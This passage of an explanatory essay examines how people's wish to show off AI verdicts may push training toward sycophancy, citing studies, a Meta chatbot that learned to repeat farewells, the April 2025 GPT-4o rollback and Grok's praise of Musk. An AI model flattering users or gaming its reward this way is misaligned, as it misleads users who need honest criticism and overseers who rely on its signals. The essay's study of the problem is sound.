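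Researchers have mostly tested trust by putting different labels on the same text, and the results depend on what they compare the AI label with. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), about 500 people judged arguments with different source labels or none. Average trust was 3.69 for arguments labelled as human, 2.93 for those labelled as AI, and in between for those with labels that mentioned both. Arguments with no label scored 2.83, so the human label raised trust and the AI label hardly changed it.

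People also rated AI-written financial advice about half a standard deviation higher when it appeared under an expert's label than when it had no label, according to *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026).

An AI label can lower trust slightly, but AI's fluent writing can more than make up for it. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), AI-written health information scored 3.92 for trust when readers thought it came from a human professional and 3.78 when they knew it came from AI. Human-written text scored 3.67 and 3.56 under the same labels. So readers trusted AI text labeled as AI more than human text labeled as human. If this carries over to quarrels, a polished AI verdict could impress the cousin more than the sister's own hurried account.

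Moral advice is closer to a verdict. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) gave people identical advice but told some that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser. Those who followed the advice rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower than the adviser's (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6, when the advice came with an argument). Yet they found the advice more plausible when they thought it was ChatGPT's (4.31 against 3.79). Perhaps people who had just followed a machine's advice while doubting its authority needed to believe the advice was good. The result suggests that a viewer can sincerely doubt ChatGPT's authority and still adopt its verdict.

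In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran a series of experiments with psychology students to test whether people learn to distrust an AI that misleads them. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with an AI adviser, and then answered those five again. In one experiment, participants never learned the correct answers. An adviser that had been wrong on all four earlier questions persuaded them on the fifth, the one they felt least sure about, 89 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for an adviser that had always been right. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to rely less on the misleading adviser.

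Someone who sees a verdict on a private quarrel will rarely get that kind of feedback. Jones and colleagues mention interpersonal matters as a case where nobody ever decisively establishes the truth.

In another of their experiments, some participants could not talk to the AI and saw only a message that gave its answer without reasons, much like a cropped screenshot. These messages persuaded people substantially less than conversations did, so a viewer may be harder to sway than the user who had the conversation. But people were no more likely to accept correct messages than false ones. A displayed verdict usually includes some reasoning, so it probably falls between a bare answer and a conversation.

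In another experiment, participants trusted AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. The human advisers were other participants arguing for an assigned answer, so they were easy to surpass. The cousin might well trust an aunt who has known both sisters for twenty years more than either kind of adviser.

Knowing that assistants flatter people may not protect viewers much. TechRadar's September 2026 headline "ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless" uses slang for flattery and expresses a suspicion that many of the student's friends will share. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people who received advice from a flattering AI. Warnings about its flattery, or about the effects of flattery, slightly lowered their trust in it and their belief that it was objective, but had little effect on how much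 its advice influenced them. These people were getting advice themselves, and a viewer who gains nothing from the flattery may take a warning more seriously.

Praise may also depend on who gives it in a way that factual advice does not. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), an interview study of people who used AI to rephrase troubling thoughts, one participant said that encouragement from someone whose opinion mattered could be taken to heart. Another said of an AI, "I really don't care about what it thinks, because it doesn't think." For viewers who feel this way, even an accurate score of 9 from an AI would lack much of the value of a teacher's praise.

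None of these experiments showed people an answer that somebody else had picked from several. They measure how much viewers trust AI in general, but don't show whether viewers take into account that the user may have asked the AI more than once.

### What people think of someone who pastes an AI's answer

A displayed output also affects what viewers think of the person who shows it. Much of the evidence comes from workplaces. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 38 per cent of US desk workers said they had received "workslop", meaning poor AI-generated work that others must deal with. These workers estimated that they lost 3.4 hours a month to it.

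Choudhuri and colleagues also surveyed 1,534 people at Microsoft about the qualities they wanted in a human colleague or an AI. Respondents cared more about a human colleague taking ownership of the result than about an AI doing so, and one explained that "people need to stand behind what they produce". Someone who pastes an AI's verdict can avoid doing that, since they win the argument if the verdict is right and can blame the AI if it is wrong.

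The recipient also has to do more work than the sender. The blog post *claude no* (2026) describes discussions between an expert and someone who pastes in replies from ChatGPT. Finding a subtle mistake takes longer than producing one, so the expert ends up checking the model's answers, often unpaid. The wife who received pages of AI text from her husband had the same complaint.

The software engineer Alex Martsinovich argues in his essay *It's rude to show AI output to people* that passing on AI text lends it the sender's good name and makes it look as though somebody has thought about it. In a survey for *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), 38 members of question-and-answer websites asked for stricter controls on AI content, and an interviewee wanted sites to label posts by bots and require sources. These people cared enough to complain, so their views don't show how a typical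 friend reacts to a screenshot.

Hiding the use of AI also has risks. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) asked people to judge texts and then told them how much AI had contributed. Some said that learning this made a text feel less warm or made them doubt the author's expertise. One wrote that even a little AI help would make them question whether an apology was sincere. Choudhuri and colleagues cite other research in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less and seemed less competent.

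The people in those studies had AI do their writing, but the student wrote the essay herself and is showing an AI's opinion of it, so her friends have less reason to think her lazy or insincere. They may still find it odd that she asked a machine for approval, or resent having to congratulate her.

### Theories that come with an AI's endorsement

*The New Crank Assault on Scientists* (2025) describes how, before the web, amateurs mailed their manifestos to random academics, who almost always put them aside. Some of the theories that strangers send to scientists now come with praise from an AI.

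Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, wrote a book about the P versus NP problem, which asks roughly whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. He used to receive about one supposed solution a month. In *P v NP Papers Galore* (2025), he reported receiving seven in two weeks, one of them followed by 41 more emails. He suggested that people who think they have a solution first ask an AI to "Give me a critical review of this paper", adding that those who can't convince an AI are unlikely to convince him.

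His advice makes sense if assistants lean towards approval. In the example of the quarrel, a single verdict for the student raised her cousin's estimate from 50 to 64 per cent, while one against her would have lowered it to 17. An AI's criticism of its own user's theory can also be stronger evidence than its praise. Fortnow's prompt asks for faults, so praise in reply to it would be stronger evidence than praise in reply to "Isn't this a breakthrough?"

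One commenter under the post replied that ChatGPT had reviewed his proof that P and NP differ, flagged no logical errors and called it worthy of peer review. He added that Coq, a program for checking proofs, had verified it. Another reader opened the files and found that the theorem called "P_not_equal_NP" stated only "True", which Coq accepts without any supporting argument. The commenter answered that the full version was stored elsewhere. A computer-checked proof is much better evidence than an AI's opinion, but someone still has to read the statement that was checked.

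Authors may also mistake politeness for endorsement. In the thread *Using AI to evaluate white papers?*, a user posted an AI's assessment of a theory on a physics forum, apparently one the forum had just removed under its ban on unpublished work. The AI called the theory "intriguing" and a good starting point. It also called a central quantity "somewhat arbitrary" and asked for substantial mathematical development, more detailed explanations and concrete predictions. A physicist would probably read the assessment as a rejection.

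Someone who dislikes one assistant's answer can try another. The undated commentary *We are in the era of Science Slop* describes a test in which two models assessed a physics paper written with AI. Gemini 3.0 called the paper a breakthrough, then reversed its verdict as soon as the commentator pointed to earlier work. GPT-5.1 recognized that the paper contributed nothing new. Neither model recognized that the paper's criteria did not apply to the theories it discussed. Newer models may do better, but whenever models disagree, someone looking for praise can show the favorable answer and leave out the criticism.

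Experts can't check everything they receive. *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution*, a New York Times article from June 2026, reported that journal editors complained of a flood of plausible AI-generated papers and proofs whose errors mathematicians struggled to spot. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt warned that "our institutions and the profession are not adapting".

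Experts also can't ignore work just because it involved AI. Quanta Magazine describes mathematicians who use AI to get real results, including one who estimated that he spent about two-thirds of his time working with it. Recipients therefore need a quick way to tell which submissions deserve attention. An AI's praise is a poor guide because it can accompany both good and bad theories.

The post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* instead advises authors to state a specific, quantitative hypothesis in a sentence or two, design an experiment that could prove it false, publicly register what they expect to find, and then run the experiment. An expert can judge the result without knowing how many times the author asked an AI for its opinion.

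## How does the wish to show an answer get into training data?

Viewers see a biased sample of an assistant's answers because users choose which ones to show. The companies that train assistants can get a biased sample too, even though they have the answers users didn't show. Users who want something to post may rate answers differently from users who only want advice. Published conversations can also become training text.

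### Private value and display value

Suppose a user's liking for an answer has two parts. The answer's private value is what it would be worth to her if nobody else ever saw it. Its display value is what she gains by showing it to others, which measures the strength of the display motive. The student's essay deserves a 7, and the assistant could give either a candid answer (a 7 with useful criticism) or a flattering 9.

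Companies use the Bradley-Terry model to turn choices into reward scores. The same formula can also predict a user's choice between two answers from the difference in her total liking for them. The larger the difference, the more likely she is to pick the answer she likes better, but the chance never reaches 100% because people's judgements vary.

As an illustration, suppose users choose between a candid answer that rates their essay 7 and a flattering one that rates it 9. Everyone privately prefers the candid answer by 0.5 because it would help them improve the essay, so users with no audience in mind pick the flattering answer 38 per cent of the time. For users who plan to show the answer to others, the flattering answer has 2.5 more display value. They therefore prefer it by 2 overall and pick it 88 per cent of the time.

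If the company pools everyone's choices, its reward model will rank the flattering answer first as soon as that answer wins more than half of them. Let q be the share of ratings that come from displaying users. Flattery wins when

0.88q + 0.38(1 − q) > 0.5,

which means when q is above 24 per cent.

Users who want to show an answer to other people can supply a large share of the ratings even if they are rare, because most people never rate anything. Suppose these users account for 100 of every 1,000 conversations and rate 10 per cent of them, while everyone else rates 2 per cent. The company then receives 10 ratings from these users and 18 from everyone else, so about 36 per cent of its ratings come from users who want to show the answer.

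The table shows the results for several values of q. The last column uses the idealised training formula from the discussion of sycophancy, with β = 5, and assumes the old assistant gave the two answers equally often.

| Displaying users' share of ratings | Ratings that favour flattery | Flattery's lead in reward score | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | −0.50 | 8% |
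| 10% | 43% | −0.29 | 19% |
| 24% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 36% | 56% | +0.23 | 76% |
| 50% | 63% | +0.53 | 93% |

If displaying users rated no more often than others, they would supply 10 per cent of the ratings, and training would still make flattery rarer. Because they rate five times as often, training makes flattery more common, even though people who prefer candour have nine in ten of the conversations. Even when displaying users supply less than 24 per cent of the ratings, each extra rating from them shrinks the candid answer's lead.

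The size of the effect also depends on how the assistant behaved before training. At 36 per cent, training roughly triples the odds of a flattering answer, so an assistant that used to flatter in one answer out of 100 would then do it in about three. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training on a biased reward changes little when the model is already nearly certain how to respond. An assistant is probably less certain about the quality of an essay than about the capital of France, so training can shift its scores and verdicts more than its factual answers.

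Nobody has measured the rating habits that this example assumes. If 10 per cent of conversations involve users who want to show the answer to someone, those users would have to rate about three times as often as others to change the ranking. They might do so because they are more pleased with the answer, or they might take a screenshot and leave without rating it. The wish to show an answer can also favour the candid one, for instance when the student wants to show a teacher that she takes criticism seriously.

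### Ratings without reasons

The company could correct for display value if it knew which ratings came from users who planned to show the answer to others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's ratings but that the reward model does not receive as input. A rater's identity is hidden context if the company pools ratings anonymously. The rater's mood, her instructions and, by the same definition, her plan to post the answer are also hidden context.

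Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained in the usual way on such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often, on average, voters prefer it to the other candidates. They assume unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers.

A Borda count is a simple majority vote when there are only two answers, but with three, an answer can win even though most people prefer another one. Suppose the assistant can also give a bare 7, with no comments, and ignore noise in people's choices. Six raters in ten have no audience in mind. They rank the 7 with criticism first, the 9 second and the bare 7 last. The other four want something to post, so they rank the 9 first, the bare 7 second and the 7 with criticism last.

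Raters prefer the 7 with criticism to each of the other two answers in 60 per cent of comparisons, so its average is 60 per cent. They prefer the 9 to the 7 with criticism in only 40 per cent of comparisons, but they always prefer the 9 to the bare 7, so its average is 70 per cent. The reward model therefore ranks the 9 first, although most raters prefer the 7 with criticism to the 9.

Comparisons also record which answer a person prefers, but they are a poor measure of how much it matters to her. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for students with low incomes. Training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The majority avoid a small annoyance, but poorer students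 miss information they need to pay for college. Similarly, if most ratings come from people who want a nice score to post, a student who needs honest criticism before an application deadline is less likely to get it.

Weighing strength of feeling would not always help her. In the example with two answers, the displaying users feel more strongly than the others. If the reward model averaged how much users liked each answer instead of counting their choices, flattery would come first once displaying users supplied 20 per cent of the ratings, rather than 24 per cent. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that a company can't always tell from comparisons alone which answer has the highest average value to users, however many it collects.

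Their experiment with real data shows that a reward model can learn a compromise no rater asked for when its training data doesn't record what each rater was looking for. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of crowdworkers' choices, some raters had looked for the more helpful answer and others for the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on these choices and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness ratings preferred the harmful answer for 4 per cent of the jailbreaks. One trained only on the helpfulness ratings did so for 52 per cent, and one trained on both sets, without labels to distinguish them, did so for 25 per cent.

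### A test with simulated users

If some users secretly want approval, training might teach an assistant to recognise and flatter only those users, or it might make the assistant more approving of everyone. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested this in a training system where a language model plays users with personal problems. The system rewards the assistant according to how the simulated user feels at the end of the conversation. Of the system's 500 standard user profiles, 24.6 per cent describe someone who privately wants to hear that they did nothing wrong, and the assistant can't see which ones.

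Zhang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, varying only the share of these validation-seekers, from 0 to 50 per cent. They then gave each copy 1,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, half of them by writers the forum had blamed.

Before training, the model cleared 34 per cent of the writers whom the forum had blamed. Copies trained without validation-seekers cleared about as many. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seekers in training raised the figure by 3 to 4 points. The rise was gradual, with no tipping point like the 24 per cent in the example above. This is consistent with the example because the model was already closer to clearing the writer in some posts than in others, so a small change in reward changes its verdict on only some posts.

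Asking for honesty made little difference. Copies trained with 24.6 or 50 per cent validation-seekers cleared blamed writers more often, by an average of 13 points when the model saw only the post and 11 points when the post ended with a request to be told if the writer was in the wrong. A student who wants criticism could therefore receive answers shaped by other people's wish for approval.

The copies were no worse at distinguishing writers who were at fault from those who were not, but they also cleared more of the writers whom the forum had not blamed. A favourable verdict is therefore slightly weaker evidence for a viewer. The untrained model cleared 61 per cent of the writers who were not at fault, so a viewer who starts at 50 per cent confidence that a writer was not at fault should move to 64 per cent after seeing the model clear them. If training raises the clearance rate for blamed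 writers to 47 per cent without changing how well the model distinguishes the two groups, the same verdict should raise the viewer's confidence only to about 61 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues then let the assistant see each user's goal during training. The trained models cleared users who wanted validation at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with blamed writers who had other goals. Hiding the goal had therefore caused the general leniency, but revealing it did not make verdicts more accurate.

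A company can't avoid the problem simply by ignoring users' own scores. In another version, an AI rated each conversation without seeing the user's profile or feelings score, and its instructions did not mention agreement. The gap between copies trained with 50 per cent validation-seekers and copies trained with none was still 13 points on posts that asked for honesty, compared with 17 under the original reward. The rater could read the users' replies, so the users' hidden wish probably affected its ratings through how pleased they sounded.

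The study by Zhang and colleagues is the best experimental evidence on how a hidden motive spreads through training, but its simulated users wanted comfort for themselves and had no audience. People who want something to post might reward a slightly different answer, such as one that concedes a small fault and so looks fairer. The study also used mainly one small model, and some of its effects varied considerably between training runs.

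### Ratings meant to influence the next answer

In these examples, users who show answers to other people rate honestly, since they prefer the 9. People can also click on something because of what they expect an algorithm to do with the click. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), using a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657, who each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions.

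Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They told the rest neither. Participants who had heard about likes and dislikes used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard about listening time. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so the difference came from what people believed about the algorithm.

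Participants may have partly done what they thought the researchers wanted. But the message about listening time did not mention likes, and people who read it still clicked on about three fewer songs than those who received no information. Cen and colleagues also varied whether participants expected personal recommendations at the end. Those who expected them used the buttons on 3.6 more songs than those who thought the study was about the general public's tastes.

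In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they try to steer the algorithms they use in everyday life. Some ignore things they like so they don't see too much of the same, and some keep separate accounts for different moods.

A user might similarly give the 9 a thumbs-up to teach the assistant to score generously, whether or not she believes the score. This would make sense if the assistant adapted to her personally. If the company only adds her click to millions of others, it will hardly affect her next score. But the participants in the music experiment changed their behaviour because of what they believed, and ChatGPT users may be wrong about what its buttons do.

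Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count can give people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with three answers, the six raters who want criticism are a majority, but they would have to lie to get it. If they claimed to prefer the bare 7 to the 9, the 9's average would fall from 70 to 40 per cent, and the 7 with criticism would win.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, under one existing method of combining different people's ratings, a single rater who lies strategically can in the worst case make the trained model almost worthless to the group. In their example, the rater reports a strong preference about a feature of the answers that nobody in the group, including the rater, really cares about. If a method removes every incentive to lie, the worst-case benefit to the group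 is at most 1/k of what the best model would provide, where k is the number of raters.

These are worst cases for a mathematical model with a fixed group of raters. One user among a billion has far less influence, but many users who want the same thing could still have an effect. The wish for a good score is common enough that they wouldn't need to coordinate.

### Love reactions at Meta

Companies seldom publish how they use clicks from ordinary users, but Meta has done so. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training models on the Love reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add by pressing and holding an answer.

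Users leave a heart on only about 0.1 per cent of answers. Ratings this rare can come largely from a small group of answers. Suppose users show 1 per cent of all answers to someone else and put a heart on 5 per cent of those, but on only 0.05 per cent of the rest. The overall rate would be 0.1 per cent, and about half of all hearts would come from the answers they showed.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the answer, and whether the user had left a heart. To test it, they had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried them. Meta can therefore predict fairly reliably before a release whether a new version will earn more hearts, without knowing why people give them. If some people give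 hearts to answers they want to show to others, the predictions will reflect that preference too.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they are correlated with continued use. When the share of answers that received a heart on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5 per cent higher. The analysis controlled for factors such as how many prompts people sent on the first day. But people who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, so the correlation doesn't show that the answers with hearts made them return.

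Han and colleagues then trained two new versions of the chatbot to earn hearts as well as to be helpful and safe, one with a small weight on hearts and one with a larger weight. In live tests with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with the small weight and 28 per cent with the larger one. The larger rise means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. In their introduction, they describe these gains as compatible with "maintaining helpfulness and safety", but their results show that the helpfulness score fell by 4 per cent with the small weight and 16 per cent with the larger one.

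The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. When a user wrote that the day was going badly, the baseline chatbot offered to listen, while the new one added that "tough times are temporary". The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because people rarely react to a refusal with a heart.

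The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The share of answers with "bye" rose from 0.7 per cent to 2 per cent in the milder version and 2.8 per cent in the stronger one. The stronger version sometimes repeated its farewell turn after turn while the user was still typing. Engineers call this reward hacking, because the model raises its score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure.

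Users evidently give hearts to say "thank you" or "goodbye" as well as to mark a good answer, and they might also give one because they plan to show the answer to someone else. The increase in hearts was largest for role-play, relationship support and casual chat. People who ask for relationship support are the most likely to receive a verdict they could show to a partner. But warm answers are also pleasant to read alone, so a preference for them isn't evidence that users plan to show them to anyone.

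No public study has isolated the wish to show an answer to others as a motive in ratings like these. To do so, researchers would need to record whether users later showed the answer to someone, or ask them why they rated it. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined how 32 AI products, including ChatGPT and Gemini, ask for feedback. They found little earlier research on how users experience these buttons, and they note that a yes-or-no vote doesn't show which aspect of an answer influenced the rater. Such votes affect how assistants behave. Frik and colleagues mention that OpenAI named a reward signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one cause of an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025.

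### Published conversations as training text

A conversation can influence a model without being rated. In March 2023, LMSYS's *Vicuna* presented a chatbot that university researchers had made from LLaMA, a base model by Meta. They trained LLaMA to write replies like ChatGPT's, using about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people could publish their ChatGPT chats. LMSYS reported that the chatbot could compete with other open models of the time.

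When a model learns by imitation, a user's decision to share a conversation works like a rating, because only published conversations become examples to copy. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests for a score and flatters the user in 300 of them. If users publish 6 per cent of the flattering conversations and 2 per cent of the candid ones, 18 flattering and 14 candid conversations end up online. A model that imitates them faithfully will flatter in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for the original assistant. This triples the odds of flattery, about as much as the ratings did in the earlier example, where users who showed answers to others supplied 36 per cent of the ratings.

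Nobody has shown that this happened with Vicuna. Most chats that people published through ShareGPT were explanations, look-ups and code, and users may have published them because they were useful to others. People mostly show portraits and roasts as screenshots, which the collection would not have included.

A published conversation also contains more than a screenshot. If the student got her 7 and her 9 in the same chat, the shared page will include both scores and everything she wrote in between. That is more honest towards viewers, but it might be a worse training example, because a model could learn from it to raise a score when the user insists.

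It is unclear how much today's leading assistants learn from published chats. Companies have far more conversations on their own servers than anyone could gather from public links, though their policies and users' settings limit which ones they may use. *ShareChat*, the collection of public links from five chatbot platforms, is available for non-commercial research only. But the original pages remain on the open web, where a company collecting training text could find them.

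### How published conversations differ

Researchers can look for traces of selection by comparing published conversations with conversations collected in other ways. *ShareChat* compares its 142,808 conversations, which date from April 2023 to October 2025, with two other collections. WildChat contains more than three million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers keep the logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations that LMSYS recorded on its own demonstration site.

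| Collection | How researchers obtained the conversations | Average turns | User messages flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ShareChat* | Public links | 4.62 | 2.9% |
| ShareGPT | Published by users | 3.51 | not given |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Recorded on a demonstration site | 2.02 | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Recorded in return for free access | 1.61 | 6.05% |

Conversations in both collections of published chats are longer on average than those in the two recorded collections. People may be more likely to publish a conversation in which something developed, or one they spent more time on. A few very long conversations also raise the average. The median is 2 turns in ShareChat and 1 in WildChat.

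Selection may also explain why ShareChat's conversations are less toxic than WildChat's, since people have good reason not to publish a chat in which they were abusive. *ShareChat* interprets the difference this way. However, LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users did not choose which conversations to publish, has a toxicity rate almost as low as ShareChat's. The difference may instead arise because WildChat is unusually toxic.

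The platforms also differ a great deal. Published conversations average 5.28 turns on ChatGPT but only 1.41 on Perplexity, which people use much like a search engine. The Perplexity figure is below the WildChat average. The share of toxic user messages ranges from 1.3 per cent on Perplexity to 4 per cent on Grok. Large gaps between published conversations and WildChat remain when only ChatGPT is considered. Published ChatGPT conversations average 5.28 turns, against 1.61 in WildChat, and 2.8 per cent of their user messages are toxic, against 6.05 per cent.

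WildChat and ShareChat still differ in who their users were and what they wanted. The average user message in WildChat is 1,993 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 135 in ShareChat. Such long messages suggest that some WildChat users pasted in large documents or ran prepared prompts, perhaps because access was free. WildChat users also knew that researchers would keep their logs, which may have changed what they wrote.

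In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) compared how users responded to answers in ShareChat and WildChat. They had a language model classify the user's next message after each answer. If the answer made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user engaged with it, the model labelled the message as accepting, checking or challenging. For example, "What is your source?" counts as checking, and "The notice says Monday" counts as challenging.

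In ShareChat, users checked or challenged 30.3 per cent of such answers, compared with 25.2 per cent in WildChat. Some people may publish a conversation because they caught the AI in a mistake. Others may want to show that it agrees with them, but have to persuade it first. Someone who pushes back until a 7 becomes a 9 would count as challenging the assistant, even though she ends up with flattery.

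Biswas and Lin warn against drawing strong conclusions from differences between the two collections. Their WildChat sample is limited to English conversations from the United States, while their ShareChat sample includes English conversations from any country. WildChat contains only ChatGPT models, whereas the ShareChat sample also includes Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Topics matter too, since conversations with unusually frequent checking and challenging were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing.

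The counting method could also affect the gap. The comparison included only answers that the user replied to, so the many people who read an answer, believed it and left are not counted as accepting it. Long conversations contribute more answers than short ones, and a user who objects ten times in one argument counts ten times. ShareChat averaged 6.9 answers with a reply per conversation, and WildChat averaged 3.3. One person reviewed a sample of the replies that the language model had classified as checking or challenging and agreed with about nine in ten, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

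To find out how people choose which conversations to share, researchers would need to compare published and unpublished conversations by the same people, on the same platform and from the same months. The companies have these records because they store the chats and create the links, but none has released such a comparison.

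## Does the loop strengthen itself or correct itself?

If ratings and published chats make the next assistant more flattering, its users will have more praise to show and reward, and the version after that may flatter them more still. Flattery could keep growing or level off, depending on how much of it carries over from one version to the next.

Let F be the number of points out of ten by which an assistant overrates the average essay. A minimal model is

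F(next version) = a + g × F(current version).

The constant a is the flattery that training would add even if the current version didn't flatter at all, for example because some raters share users' mistakes. The gain g is how much each point of flattery in the current version adds to the next version.

Suppose a is 0.1 and the first version is candid. With a gain of 0.5, the next three versions overrate essays by 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175 points, and the overrating settles at 0.2. With a gain of 0.8, it settles at 0.5. With a gain of 1, it rises by 0.1 with every version, and with a higher gain, each rise is larger than the last. In practice, the overrating would stop growing once every essay got a 10.

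When the gain is below 1, flattery settles at a / (1 − g), so the same increase in gain raises flattery more when the gain is already high. Suppose a is 0.1. If showing answers to others raises the gain from 0.3 to 0.5, flattery settles at 0.2 instead of 0.14. If it raises the gain from 0.6 to 0.8, flattery doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

However, a flattering assistant isn't proof of a loop. A constant of 0.5 with no gain produces the same level of flattery, 0.5, as a constant of 0.1 with a gain of 0.8. The two cases would differ only after a company removed all the flattery from one version. The next version would then go straight back to 0.5 if there were no gain, but with the gain it would return to only 0.1 and then climb slowly.

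### What raises and lowers the gain

If users' taste for praise doesn't change, it belongs in the constant. Users' ratings add to the gain if flattery changes who rates or what raters want, for example if a feed full of 9s leads more students to ask for one. They also add to the gain if a company trains each version from the last instead of starting afresh. In the earlier example, ratings from users who wanted something to show roughly tripled the odds of flattery. Three such rounds would raise an assistant's rate of flattery from one answer in 100 to about one in five.

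Retention could also strengthen the loop. Han and colleagues found that people who gave Meta's chatbot more hearts were more likely to keep using it. If flattery keeps the users who enjoy it and drives away those who don't, a growing share of the ratings will come from people who enjoy it. When users post a 9 that a chatbot gave them, they also give it free publicity, which is probably most effective with people who would like a 9 themselves.

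The loop weakens when viewers discount AI praise, because users then have less reason to post a score of 9. Ridicule weakens it further by making the post embarrassing. The company can also weaken it by giving user ratings less weight or penalising flattery during training.

Users may not want more flattery than they already get. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or whether to share it. Before some decisions, participants talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one told to be more sycophantic. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and less enjoyable (by 0.03), and were no keener to use it again.

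Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred flattering answers, but they compared flattery with criticism. Their result is consistent with Conlon and Schwardmann's if people like roughly the amount of flattery that current assistants provide. Flattery beyond that point would then not raise ratings, which would limit the loop's gain. But the participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment weren't going to show the conversation to anyone, and someone who wants a screenshot to share may prefer a more flattering answer.

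### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT then praised almost any idea a user had, however impractical or harmful. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". In the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), it explained that the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the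 clicks probably amplified the shift.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which don't involve real users, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare how users react to different versions, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the positive signals from users.

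By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Meanwhile, users were posting screenshots of the praise on social media, often to mock it. VentureBeat also mentions growing concern among AI experts and former executives. In its first account, OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". In its second, it attributed the rollback to early usage and internal signals, "including user feedback", and did not mention screenshots. The screenshots may have sped up the rollback, but neither account shows by how much.

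The private tests and the public reaction conflicted, possibly because each person in an A/B test sees only the praise for her own ideas. As with the IQ estimates, praise looks less credible once screenshots show that other people get it too.

The rollback removed a sudden rise in flattery. OpenAI also promised changes that could reduce the gain in later versions, such as testing for sycophancy before each release and letting problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

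### Grok's praise of Elon Musk

In November 2025, X users found that Grok, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, would rank Musk above almost anyone. In examples from Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*, Grok rated Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, picked him to beat Mike Tyson in a fight, and called him "a better movie star than Tom Cruise and a better communist than Joseph Stalin".

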